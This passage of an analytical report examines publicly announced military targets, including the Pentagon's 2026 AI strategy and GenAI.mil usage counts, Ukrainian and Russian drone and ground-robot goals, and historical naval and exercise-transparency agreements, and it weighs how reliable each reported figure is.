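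Senators from both parties supported the programme, and most of their criticism was that it was too slow or too small. Shaheen pointed out that Ukrainian companies changed their drones every two weeks, not every six months. Senator Richard Blumenthal thought even $2 billion was "totally inadequate". Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether the Pentagon was creating demand that would outstrip supply, and the August figures suggest his concern was justified. None of them argued that China or Russia might respond to the target by building more drones.

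### The AI strategy of January 2026

On 9 January, the Department of War (2026) issued its AI strategy, a six-page memorandum in which Hegseth ordered the whole department to become "AI-first". He set several kinds of targets, but outsiders can check only some of them.

| Target | Deadline | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| AI models for three million personnel, at all levels of secrecy | none | user numbers in speeches and press releases |
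| New commercial models in use within 30 days of public release | continuing | announcements of new models |
| First demonstrations of seven "pace-setting projects" | July 2026 | little |
| Measures of how fast projects deploy and update AI | reported monthly | nothing regular |
| Funding decisions based mainly on usage and "mission impact" | none | budgets, but not the reasons for them |

Three of the seven projects concern fighting. Swarm Forge looks for new ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution" (the steps from finding a target to striking it). Ender's Foundry builds simulations. Of the two intelligence projects, Open Arsenal is supposed to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", and Project Grant is about deterrence. The last two are for office work. One, GenAI.mil, is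 a website where staff can use commercial AI models, and almost all the public numbers are about it.

A Chinese planner would presumably find the most visible part of the strategy among the least threatening, and care more about Agent Network and Open Arsenal. Hegseth set no public quantity for either, and he put some other initiatives in a classified annex.

Each project had to hold a first demonstration with its future users within six months, by 9 July. Project leaders had to show two senior officials their progress every month, but Hegseth did not require anyone to publish it. GenAI.mil was in wide use by July, but public accounts of the website do not establish whether the other six projects held their demonstrations on time, or at all.

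The 30-day rule has had a slow start. GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini models, and the Pentagon soon announced plans to add OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Both arrived on 31 August 2026, almost eight months after the memorandum. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, called their arrival "long-anticipated". According to Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, the Pentagon approved OpenAI's product for unclassified work after "months of security testing". The delay did not strictly breach the rule, because bringing in a new supplier may take longer than updating an existing one. But it shows how hard the 30-day limit will be to meet if officials keep testing as thoroughly.

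### Counting GenAI.mil's users

The three million people in the memorandum are those who should have AI models "in the hands", whether or not they use them. If access is enough, the Pentagon nearly met the target within days of opening the website, because it gave the tool to almost its entire workforce. The target was still unmet in September if the models must also be available for secret and top-secret work, which a senior official described that month as a future step.

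Officials prefer to report how many people have used GenAI.mil. They counted more than a million users in the first two months, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*, and almost 1.7 million by early July, according to Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. In late September James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, still put the total at 1.7 million. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, quotes his estimate that about 500,000 of those users used generative AI "pretty much every day".

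That same week Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher number from another official. The two figures cannot both be correct for the same people at the same date, because anyone who used the site that week also counts toward its all-time total. Mazol may have repeated an old figure, since the total had supposedly not changed in nearly three months. ChatGPT's arrival could also have brought in many new users, or the two officials may have counted different things, such as people and accounts.

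| What the figure counts | Number | Share of three million |
|---|---|---|
| Users in one week, September 2026 | more than 2 million | over 67% |
| People who have ever used it, September 2026 | 1.7 million | 57% |
| People who use AI almost every day, September 2026 | about 500,000 | 17% |

Journalists can add to the confusion. On 12 June DefenseScoop (2026), citing the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, reported that 1.5 million personnel were using GenAI.mil. Three days later, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) called them "daily users". Mazol later estimated that only about a third of that number used it daily.

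It is also unclear when the department had 80,000 AI users. Michael gave that number for December, just as GenAI.mil opened, but Mazol gave it for the beginning of the second Trump administration, 11 months earlier. Nearly all the growth came from the new website if Michael's date is right, but some of it could have happened before the website existed if Mazol's is.

### How to raise a usage figure

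By May 2026, GenAI.mil had handled more than 57 million prompts from 1.3 million users, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). That is about 44 prompts per user over more than five months, or roughly two a week. Use must have varied widely, with some people using the tool constantly and others trying it only once, but each counts as one user.

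Managers can raise the number of AI users without changing how anyone works. In the first weeks of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon put up posters that "highly encouraged" employees to use it, and all the main branches of the armed forces later made it their preferred AI system. The department has since moved an existing AI search tool, GAMECHANGER, onto the site. According to the Department of Defense, Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, said the move would simplify access and help GAMECHANGER reach new customers. These are sensible reasons, but the move also means that anyone who keeps using GAMECHANGER will now visit GenAI.mil.

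In the memorandum, Hegseth ordered Stanley's office to measure both usage and "mission impact", and wrote that future funding decisions would "principally" depend on the results, which gives managers a reason to care about the user count. Impact is much harder to measure than usage. Suppose all 100 clerks in one unit use AI once a month to format a memo, while in another unit of 100 only ten analysts use it, but they do so every day to find enemy launchers. Monthly usage is 100 per cent in the first unit and 10 per cent in the second. If funding depended on usage alone, the clerks' unit would get more. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which holds that once people are rewarded for a measure, it tends to stop measuring what it was meant to.

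Much of the known use is office work. One example appears in the headline of Hale (2026), *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, and an official photograph shows a sergeant using the tool to help with contracts. Office work matters to an army, which needs people to order ammunition and arrange its transport. If each of the 500,000 frequent users saved an hour a day, the department would gain the working time of 62,500 extra full-time staff. The Pentagon says that the tool has cut many tasks "from months to days", but it has not published the evidence needed to check this or to tell how much of the saved time helps combat units.

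Harper also reported in September that more than 100,000 people use Maven, the battlefield-data system. That is a seventeenth of the number who have tried GenAI.mil, but the figure may be more useful to a foreign analyst because Maven's users are much more likely to be choosing targets.

### Computing capacity and other obstacles

Stanley worries most about a shortage of computing power. "AI is getting put into everything," he told a conference in September. "That scares me, mainly because of capacity." He wanted the department to choose the right size of model for each task to reduce its running costs. Tying funding to usage can work against that goal, because it gives managers who want a bigger budget a reason to encourage more prompts even when a simpler tool would do.

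DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* described mixed reactions and many questions among service members and officials soon after the launch. Later adoption figures suggest that many people overcame their doubts or at least tried the tool, though employees may log in because their superiors urge them to, without finding it helpful.

Hegseth blamed internal rules for most delays. His list of "blockers" included security approvals, testing, contracting, hiring and limits on sharing data. He set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that could waive any requirement not set by law, and told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". Some of the rules probably waste time, but testing is also how an organisation discovers that a system does not work. Scharre's V-22 example shows the danger of skipping it.

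### "Imperfect alignment"

Hegseth used the word "race" five times in the memorandum, once in the phrase "AI arms race". He wrote that "speed wins" and that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not estimate either set of risks or define alignment, which usually means making an AI system reliably pursue what its designers or users intend.

A sympathetic reader could take the sentence as ordinary advice about trade-offs. No AI model is perfect, and a soldier with a slightly flawed tool may be better off than one with none. But the sentence covers both GenAI.mil and Agent Network. The argument is reasonable for GenAI.mil, where a person can usually correct a bad draft, but weaker for Agent Network, where an error could contribute to a strike on the wrong target before anyone noticed.

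The Pentagon's top AI officer later defended the general approach against calls for slower AI development, saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", according to Graham. This is the deterrence model in brief, and it is a good reply to people who want the United States to stop alone, but not to a proposal for both sides to slow down together. If both sides accepted Hegseth's sentence, they would probably shorten testing, as Scharre feared.

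At the March hearing, Reed warned that large numbers of autonomous systems increased the chance of miscalculation. Senator Mark Kelly noted that Congress had not yet decided how the military may use AI in lethal operations. Before the Pentagon rapidly expanded production, he wanted to know whether a person must make the final decision to strike. General Steven Marks, who led the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, replied that every system had to comply with the law of armed conflict, which did not answer Kelly's question. In his memorandum, Hegseth also told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts so that companies could not impose stricter limits.

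Hegseth wrote that the United States led in military AI and had to build on that lead, while Wicker said the country was "years behind the curve" in small drones and had to catch up. Both concluded that the country had to do more, so a better estimate of who is ahead might not have persuaded either of them to slow down.

There is little evidence of how China and Russia read these targets. American accounts of Drone Dominance and the AI memorandum describe no official reaction from either government, and no study of responses to them comparable to Easton's study of Chinese responses to Hellscape has been found. Both governments could easily have read the memorandum and followed the tracker. But if Chinese or Russian drone purchases rise in 2027, the war in Ukraine will be an obvious alternative to the American targets as an explanation.

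Rivals' influence on the American side is easier to document. Marks told the senators that Russia's Rubicon, a drone organisation outside the normal command structure, showed the advantage of organising forces around autonomy. West said that adversaries were already making small drones "by the millions at low cost". Both men were asking Congress for continued support, so their statements show that they used rivals' programmes to argue for American drones, but not how much less the Pentagon would have spent if those programmes had not existed.

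## Ukraine and Russia: targets set during a war

Ukraine and Russia set targets for drones and robots while using them against each other every day. If the Ukrainian defence ministry delivers robots late, soldiers notice at once because they have to carry the ammunition themselves, within reach of enemy drones. Foreign readers find it harder to tell whether targets are met, because both governments publish the figures that suit them and keep others secret.

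### Three goals for Ukraine's ground robots

In April 2026 the press reported three targets for Ukraine's ground robots, uncrewed vehicles that mostly carry supplies. Two came from Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister. According to Military Times' *Ukraine to field 25,000 ground robots in push to replace soldiers* (2026), he said Ukraine would contract 25,000 robots in the first half of the year, more than double the total for 2025. He also wanted robots to handle "100% of frontline logistics", but set no date.

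The third target came from Mykola Zinkevych, who commands one brigade's ground-robot unit. Melkozerova (2026), in *Inside Ukraine’s robot war revolution*, quotes him as saying that "our goal for 2026" was to replace up to 30 per cent of personnel "in the most difficult areas of the front" with technology. "Our" could refer to his brigade or the whole army. Sereda retold the interview in *The robot revolution*, with the headline claim that "Ukraine aims to replace 30% of its frontline troops with combat vehicles". This turned one commander's goal into a national one, dropped "up to" and extended the target from the most difficult areas to the entire front. The 30 per cent robot force attributed to Russia had also changed as writers copied it.

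| Goal | Who stated it | Deadline | Public result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract 25,000 ground robots | Fedorov, as defence minister | end of June 2026 | over 22,000 contracted by July |
| Robots do all front-line logistics | Fedorov, as defence minister | none | four times as many missions in October as in January |
| Technology replaces up to 30 per cent of personnel in the hardest sectors | Zinkevych, a unit commander | 2026 | no public count |

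Fedorov's first target was for contracts, and a contracted robot may not exist yet. Within a week, this distinction was missing from headlines. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine orders 25,000 ground robots* (2026) used the present tense in its title but described a plan in its text, and Military Times wrote in its headline that Ukraine would "field" the robots. A reader of either headline could have expected 25,000 new robots at the front by July.

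That month, after the deadline had passed, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported in *Over 22,000 UGVs contracted since the start of 2026* (2026) that 88 per cent of the promised contracts were in place. The ministry wrote only that "thousands" of robots had reached units. It gave an exact number for an online marketplace where units choose their own equipment, which had supplied 2,069. By the ministry's count, the same marketplace had supplied 62 in 2025. Deliveries were clearly growing, but an outsider could not work out what share of the 22,000 had arrived. The Pentagon's public tracker for Drone Dominance is much more informative, but the Pentagon is not trying to hide its stocks from an army it is fighting.

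In April, manufacturers had warned of delays. Ihor Fedirko, who heads an industry association, told Melkozerova that factories could meet the demand and that the bottleneck was state procurement and the army's ability to master the machines. The chief executive of Tencore, which makes a popular model, said many companies had still received no money for the year.

### Counting missions

Ukrainian units log every successful ground-robot mission in the army's battlefield software. Farrell (2026), in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*, reports 7,511 such missions in January and 31,398 in October. The mission count is a better measure of how well robots keep soldiers supplied than contracts are, because a robot that sits in a warehouse or breaks down adds nothing to it.

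The mission figures still do not show how close Ukraine is to 100 per cent, because they do not include the number of supply runs that soldiers and crewed vehicles still make. The October figure works out at about 1,000 missions a day along a 1,200-kilometre front, or less than one per kilometre. That could be a tenth of all supply runs or most of them.

Units also earn points for missions and can exchange them for drones, robots and jammers. The scheme sends equipment to the units that use it, but it also gives them a reason to log every trip and perhaps to make two trips when one would be enough. Part of the growth could therefore come from better record-keeping, but this is unlikely to explain a fourfold rise, since the number of units using ground robots also rose from 67 in November 2025 to 167 in March 2026.

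Flying drones still carry out far more missions than ground robots. In July, Ukraine's drone units flew or drove 449,000 missions, while ground robots completed 23,700, according to Censor.NET's *AFU unmanned systems units carried out over 449,000 missions in July* (2026).

### Robots in place of infantry

President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said in April that robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months and spared as many soldiers from the most dangerous work. His claim counts each mission as one soldier spared, but one soldier might have made dozens of the trips, and a 300-kilogram load would have needed several people to carry it.

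RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) points out that people control the robots remotely, so they do not drastically reduce the number of personnel an army requires. Zinkevych could reach his 30 per cent target in the worst sectors while Ukraine still needed nearly as many soldiers as before, with more of them working from shelters at a distance. That would still be a large gain for Ukraine, which struggles to recruit infantry.

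Zelenskyy also announced that Ukraine had for the first time captured an enemy position "using exclusively unmanned platforms". Zinkevych, whose unit carried out the attack in Kharkiv region in the summer of 2025, gave more detail. An infantry group waited five kilometres away. One explosive-laden robot blew up the entrance to a Russian shelter, and as a second approached, the Russians held up a cardboard sign offering to surrender. Drones escorted two prisoners to the Ukrainian lines. The infantry then walked in and took control of the position without firing a shot.

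In September 2026, when he was no longer a minister, Fedorov presented a project called the Army of Robots at a technology conference in Lviv. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s former defense minister launches ‘Manhattan Project’ for killer robots*, reports two deadlines. Fedorov wants a first confirmed battlefield result from a "humanoid-like" robot within six months. Within a year, he wants an assault in which robots do the most dangerous parts with no infantry alongside them. He no longer has a ministry budget and is appealing to engineers, start-ups and investors. Because six months leaves no time for research, he plans to begin with companies whose weapons have already been tested.

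By a generous reading, the Kharkiv attack met the one-year target before he set it. On a stricter reading, the robots would also have to hold the ground. Early that November, Russian sources reported an attack by 28 armed Ukrainian ground robots near Lyman, according to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. The report came from the side under attack, so it was not Ukrainian publicity, but a Russian unit might also exaggerate the force it faced. Fedorov's humanoid target is harder to meet because a tracked vehicle with a machine gun would not qualify.

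### Russia's plan for 78,800 drone troops

Russia did not say how large its new drone branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, would be. The independent Russian outlet IStories found the figures in military documents that officials had put online, apparently by mistake. A forestry college in the Russian Far East had published the fullest version, 11 pages marked "For Official Use Only". *Russia Aims to Recruit 80,000 Contract Soldiers for Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026) reports that the defence ministry wanted 78,800 people by the end of 2026. About 58,000 would be students, graduates of drone courses, former aviation personnel and women with relevant training. Another 10,800 would be conscripts who signed professional contracts, and the last 10,000 would transfer from other units. Excluding the transfers, the plan would add about 69,000 contract soldiers to the armed forces.

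The document is better evidence of Russian intentions than a speech would be, because the ministry did not write it to impress foreigners. It also allows a rare check on what Ukraine believed. General Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said in January that Russia had about 80,000 people in drone units and planned to have 165,500 by the end of the year, as FDD's Long War Journal's *Russian military launches recruitment drive for drone units* (2026) reported. Adding 78,800 to his starting figure gives 158,800, which is within about 4 per cent of his forecast. The American missile estimates of 1960 were much less accurate. However, Ukrainian intelligence may have obtained the same document, and it is easier to learn a rival's plan than to predict whether it will work.

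The public evidence about results comes from several measures that do not match.

| What officials counted | When | Figure | Compared with 78,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists trained | first half of 2026 | over 8,000 | about 10 per cent |
| People who had joined | late July | about 40,000 | 51 per cent |
| Share of the "selection" plan met | mid-November | 98.7 per cent | about 77,800, if the plan had not changed |

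In July the Conflict Intelligence Team (CIT), a group of Russian open-source investigators, judged the plan a failure. The schedule required about 34,400 people by the middle of the year, but the ministry had announced just over 8,000 trained, according to DonPress's *В рф провалили план по беспилотным войскам* (2026). CIT blamed slower recruitment in general and a poor response from students, many of whom feared a transfer to assault units. About a week later Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, announced that 40,000 had joined. CIT's *Mobilization in Russia for July 28-30, 2026* (2026) compared this figure with the ministry's 8,000. Both figures could be true if most recruits were still waiting for training or had joined without it.

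The leaked papers suggest that training was the tighter constraint. In December 2025 the ministry's 61 first-stage training organisations had room for about 1,600 people at a time. Training 69,000 newcomers there in a year would allow each only eight or nine days. The ministry may have added places since, and some recruits could already fly a drone.

Ukraine's own intelligence does not point to a failure either. Syrskyi put the Russian force at 101,000 in early April, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia plans to increase its Unmanned Systems Forces to 165,500* (2026). The force had grown by 21,000 since January, almost exactly the pace needed to reach 165,500 by December. But transfers could account for some of the rise, and Ukraine has a reason to make the Russian build-up look formidable when it asks allies for help.

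Viktor Goremykin, a deputy defence minister, gave the 98.7 per cent figure in an interview reported by RIA Novosti's *План по отбору в войска беспилотных систем выполнили на 98,7%* (2026). He gave no total, so nobody outside the ministry can tell whether it had lowered the plan during the year. *Russian Officials Fined for Failing to Meet War Recruitment Targets* (Safronov, 2026) reports that courts and regulators have been fining lower-level officials for missing recruitment targets, which gives those officials a reason to inflate their counts. Even an accurate total could overstate the number of drone operators. IStories found that additions to the contracts let commanders move recruits to the infantry at any time, despite promises to the contrary. Russia has probably signed up tens of thousands of people for the new branch, but the evidence that it has trained that many new operators is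 much weaker.

### From lorries to robots and back

The contest over front-line supplies shows how one side's measures prompted the other's. Earlier in the war, ordinary vehicles carried food and ammunition to the front and brought the wounded back. As Russia flew more first-person-view drones, vehicles near the front became easy targets and Ukrainian units largely had to stop using them there, Farrell writes. Ukrainian commanders at first doubted that ground robots would help, partly because they had few skilled operators. A handful of brigades tried them anyway, and the command changed its mind because the robots worked well enough and the area within reach of drones kept widening.

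By March 2026, 167 units had ground robots. When Fedorov announced his target in April, he was speeding up a change that had already begun, more because of Russian drones than because of any minister.

Russia expanded its own fleet of supply robots, and the leaked plan included 12 companies of them. Ukraine then hunted these robots. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) reports the Ukrainian claim that the losses were forcing Russia to send troops and armoured vehicles back on supply runs, which the robots were meant to avoid. The article also gives a Ukrainian General Staff tally of 3,213 Russian ground robots since 2022. The two counts must measure different things, since the one for 2026 alone is higher than the one for nearly five years. "Hit" may include robots that Russia repaired, or two drone crews may have claimed the same robot after both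 struck it. Both figures are far above the "several hundred" ground robots delivered to Russian forces in 2024.

A similar exchange took place over long-range drones. In mid-2025 Syrskyi called for more interceptor drones, which destroy other drones in flight, to protect Ukrainian cities, and warned that Russia was developing versions of its Geran attack drone with turbojet engines, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine’s Armed Forces*. A faster drone is harder for a small interceptor to catch. More than a year later Fedorov still listed cheaper missiles against jet-powered drones among his project's three priorities, so Ukraine evidently still lacked a countermeasure it could afford in quantity.

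Each side took these steps mainly in response to weapons that were destroying its vehicles or reaching its cities, and less in response to announcements. Russia copied some of Ukraine's organisation. It announced a separate drone branch in December 2024, after Ukraine had created one, and FDD's Long War Journal notes that it has also drawn on Ukraine's "Drone Line" initiative. But Russian officers could see those organisations at work and did not have to rely on a published number. Targets may have affected the size of the response more than its kind, for example by leading Ukrainian manufacturers to expand before they received contracts.

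### How much of the equipment uses AI

Jamming gave both armies a reason to want AI, because a drone that recognises its target can finish the attack after the pilot's signal fails. Syrskyi said in 2025 that Russia was using target-recognition software and fibre-optic cables on its first-person-view drones.

Russia has probably gone further with at least one drone model, the V2U. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes Ukrainian examinations of intercepted V2Us, which lacked the radio parts an operator would need to control them but carried a computer powerful enough for AI software. In combat, V2Us flew through jamming, chose targets and seemed to coordinate by recognising painted markings. Bondar concludes that the V2U is likely fully autonomous and that Russia kept developing it despite civilian casualties.

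One model cannot show how common such drones are. Bondar also counted 705 "AI-relevant" components from Russian uncrewed systems, more than half of them from American companies, but the category includes memory chips and sensors that a drone could carry without using AI. She concludes that the war has produced systems that can do particular tasks at the front autonomously, but not "comprehensive autonomy".

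None of the headline counts measures AI. Ukraine's 22,000 robots are overwhelmingly supply vehicles, and RAND describes robots in such roles as remotely operated. Giving them enough onboard computing power to act alone would make them much more expensive. Mission totals do not separate robots with AI from those without, and neither does the Russian claim that uncrewed systems take part in up to 80 per cent of fire missions. Russia's plan to recruit 78,800 people suggests that it will continue to depend on people, since a ministry that expected software to replace most pilots soon would have less reason to recruit so many. Bondar also reports that Russia expects to need a million drone specialists by 2030, including civilians. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service presents the same million as a training target, which is a stronger commitment than a forecast of demand.

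### What war reveals and what it hides

Both governments have urgent reasons to exaggerate. Ukraine has to keep its allies paying, and Tencore's chief executive said that European finance allowed most companies to survive. Russia has to persuade recruits that the drone forces are a safe and growing career. Yet bad equipment does not last long in either army. In *Ukraine's drone war comes down to earth*, Kirichenko describes how soldiers and small companies test ideas under fire, and some fail quickly while others spread. Peacetime forces have no equivalent test, so the Pentagon could buy 340,000 drones, use them in exercises and still not know how many would get through Chinese jamming.

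Combat exposes poor machines more readily than it exposes false totals. Ukraine can recover a V2U and take it apart, but two Ukrainian counts of Russian ground robots differ by hundreds, and outsiders don't know how many of Fedorov's target of 25,000 have arrived.

The war is also a poor test of whether announcements provoke a rival. A security dilemma depends on each side being unsure what the other intends, and Ukrainians have had no such doubt since the invasion. They would have built robots even if Russia had never published a figure. China and the United States have not fought each other with drones, so their planners have no wrecks of the other's drones to examine and must rely more on tests, budgets and announced targets. Announcements seem to have played a small part in Ukraine, but that is no reason to expect the same in the Pacific.

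## Transparency and confidence-building measures in other weapon fields

Ukraine and Russia learn about each other's drones by taking apart the wrecks. Rivals at peace cannot do this, but they can agree to tell each other what weapons they have and how their forces will behave. Over the past century, rivals have made such agreements about battleships, encounters at sea, army exercises and nuclear missiles. Some agreements also provided for verification, which means checking a state's declarations through inspections, sensors or records. It is hard to tell how much the agreements reduced tensions, because governments tend to sign them when relations are already improving or money is running short.

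### Battleships, 1922 to 1936

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited their capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers by which navies then measured their strength. The treaty text, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), let the United States and the British Empire rebuild their capital fleets up to 525,000 tons each, Japan up to 315,000, and France and Italy up to 175,000 each. These limits set a ratio of 5:5:3 for the three largest navies. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons.

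The treaty listed the name and tonnage of each of the 70 ships that the five countries could keep. The United States, Britain and Japan had to get rid of almost all their others. A navy had six months to make each unwanted ship useless for war by removing its guns, ammunition and either armour or engines, and 18 months to sink it, break it up or turn it into a target. Because the limits were below existing levels, most of the five scrapped large numbers of battleships, according to the Department of Defense. Governments also had to tell each other when they laid the keel of a replacement. In 1909 a Vickers executive had walked out on the ice at Danzig to find out this kind of information.

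There were no inspections, so each navy relied on its attachés, newspapers and spies. These were usually enough for battleships, which take years to build in yards that people can see. But a ship's weight was harder for outsiders to check than the number of ships, and several navies later built cruisers heavier than they declared.

Cruisers were the main gap in the Washington Naval Treaty. It capped them at 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number, so navies built more and bigger ones. Costlow, an American analyst and former Pentagon official, cites this in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (2022) as an example of competition moving to whatever an agreement leaves out. He quotes the historian Sadao Asada, who wrote that Japan led the world in heavy cruiser design and meant these ships to be "substitutes" for battleships. In 1930 the United States, Britain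 and Japan agreed to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines too, according to EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*.

Many Japanese officers had hated the ratio from the start. Their navy had wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage and got 60, a difference of 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the maximum size. On the day Japan accepted, the senior officer Katō Kanji shouted through tears that, for him, war with America started now. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and on 15 January 1936 its delegates walked out of talks on a successor. Few Americans worried. The Los Angeles Times cheerfully declared, "So now for a naval race!", as quoted by the U.S. Naval Institute.

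Costlow doubts that the treaty caused much restraint. Britain had told its armed forces in 1919 to assume no great war for ten years, and was already cutting its navy. The US Congress wanted to balance the budget. Katō Tomosaburō, the Japanese navy minister, had planned a fleet of eight battleships and eight armoured cruisers, but said privately that there was "no chance of building" it and that he wanted an excuse to drop it. An American naval article of April 1922, reprinted in Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), also argued that Japan's naval spending had become so dangerous at home that the country had to attend the conference.

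But Costlow also quotes a message in which Japan's naval leaders told Katō, when the talks seemed close to failure, that a breakdown would bring a building competition "far keener than at present", which Japan could not win. They evidently thought the agreement would change what the Americans built. Tight budgets can explain why each government wanted to stop, but not how three governments stopped at the same time, and Japan's naval budget had grown almost fivefold between 1917 and 1921.

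Friendship doesn't explain why the battleship limits held for about 14 years either. While its delegates were negotiating, Japan changed its official description of the United States from a "hypothetical" enemy to an "inevitable" one.

Costlow's most serious criticism is that the treaty made war more likely because Britain and the United States got used to restraint and rearmed too slowly. In September 1941 Japanese leaders wrote that American naval strength would overtake theirs within about a year, which gave them a reason to attack soon. Costlow's warning about one-sided restraint is fair, but the treaty's limits had lapsed almost five years earlier, and even under them the United States had often chosen to build less than it was allowed. Its naval building did not keep pace with Japan's between 1921 and 1938, whereas Richardson's equations would have predicted a stronger American reaction.

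### Encounters at sea

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships began to meet regularly far from home. They shadowed each other, crossed each other's paths and sometimes collided. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the historian David Winkler attributes the incidents to the American war in Vietnam, the short distances at which the two fleets operated, and the growth of the Soviet navy after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962.

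The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union agreed in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Incidents at Sea Agreements*. Naval staff did most of the negotiating and needed only two sessions of nine days each. The encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes this speed to the practical nature of the discussion. John Warner, then US navy secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

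The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union limits behaviour instead of weapons. *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016) lists the main rules. Ships must keep clear of each other to avoid any risk of collision, and must not manoeuvre in ways that hinder the other side's formations. They should also avoid manoeuvres in busy shipping lanes. Ships spying on the other fleet must stay at a safe distance, which the agreement does not give in metres. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each side normally gives three to five days' notice of any action that might endanger ships or aircraft. In 1973 the two governments also promised not to make mock attacks on each other's civilian ships.

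Such rules did not need inspectors, who could not have enforced them anyway, because the crew of a ship that had to swerve saw what happened. The ship's navy could complain to the other side's naval attaché, and officers from both navies met every year to review the incidents. They did this mostly in private, so neither government had to defend its captains in public.

Historians generally think that dangerous encounters became rarer after the 1972 agreement. Incident counts from before and after it are hard to compare because they depend on what each navy called an incident, and they cannot show what would have happened without the rules. Serious incidents still occurred. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters that the Soviet Union claimed as its own. In April 2016 Russian aircraft repeatedly flew close to the destroyer USS Donald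 Cook in the Baltic. Winkler covers that episode in the updated edition of his history, according to Washington University in St. Louis.

The order of events is more useful for judging cause. Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed major agreements at the same summit in 1972, so better relations clearly made it easier to finish the naval agreement. But the Americans had proposed it four years earlier, and the Soviet Union had agreed to talks almost a year before the two governments announced the summit. The encyclopedia entry stresses collisions between Soviet warships and American destroyers as the reason for urgency. The agreement survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the tense early 1980s and the end of the Soviet Union.

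Submarines offer a rough comparison, because the United States insisted on leaving out rules for encounters between them, presumably to avoid discussing where its own were. American and Russian submarines collided under the Barents Sea in February 1992 and again in March 1993, even though relations between the two countries were the best they had been for decades. Rules might not have prevented these accidents, however, because submarines are hard to detect.

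The United States and China signed a weaker agreement in January 1998, which provided for annual meetings about safety at sea but set no rules of conduct. The meetings alone did not prevent a collision near Hainan in April 2001 between a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance aircraft, in which the Chinese pilot died.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea (IncSea) agreement did not slow the naval competition. The Soviet Union went on building ships, and the agreement gave it no reason to stop. American and Russian delegations celebrated the agreement's fortieth anniversary in Washington in 2012. No celebration seemed to be planned for the fiftieth, which fell three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, suggested that this "may not be a bad thing".

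### Army exercises in Europe

A large military exercise looks much like the start of an invasion, since both involve moving troops and tanks towards a border. Thirty-five countries tried to reduce the anxiety this caused in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a broad agreement on European security. They agreed to announce exercises of more than 25,000 troops 21 days ahead, but this notice was voluntary, and host countries could decide whether to invite observers.

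The same countries reached a stricter agreement in Stockholm in September 1986. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*, NATO and the Soviet Union disagreed until the last few days about how large an exercise had to be to require notice, with NATO wanting a lower threshold. They settled on 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, which NATO's military advisers thought would make little practical difference. From 1990 the participants extended the rules in a series of Vienna Documents.

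| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, from 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Size that requires notice | over 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
| Observers | if invited | required, usually from 17,000 troops | required, usually from 13,000 troops |
| Inspections | none | up to three a year in each country, with no right to refuse | the same, plus visits to bases |

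The inspections were the most important change. Under the CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986), a country that suspected undeclared activity could demand an inspection. The host had to answer within 24 hours and admit up to four inspectors within 36 hours of the request, and they could inspect for two days. In August 1987, American officers inspected an exercise near Minsk, the first such inspection in the Soviet Union.

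Each November governments had to exchange a calendar of the next year's exercises, and they had to include any exercise of more than 40,000 troops in plans exchanged a year before that calendar. Suddenly gathering a huge force for "training" would therefore break the rules immediately. The Vienna Documents added yearly reports on forces, military budgets and plans to deploy major weapons. Governments thus had to give one another some of the information that outsiders usually have to infer from announced targets.

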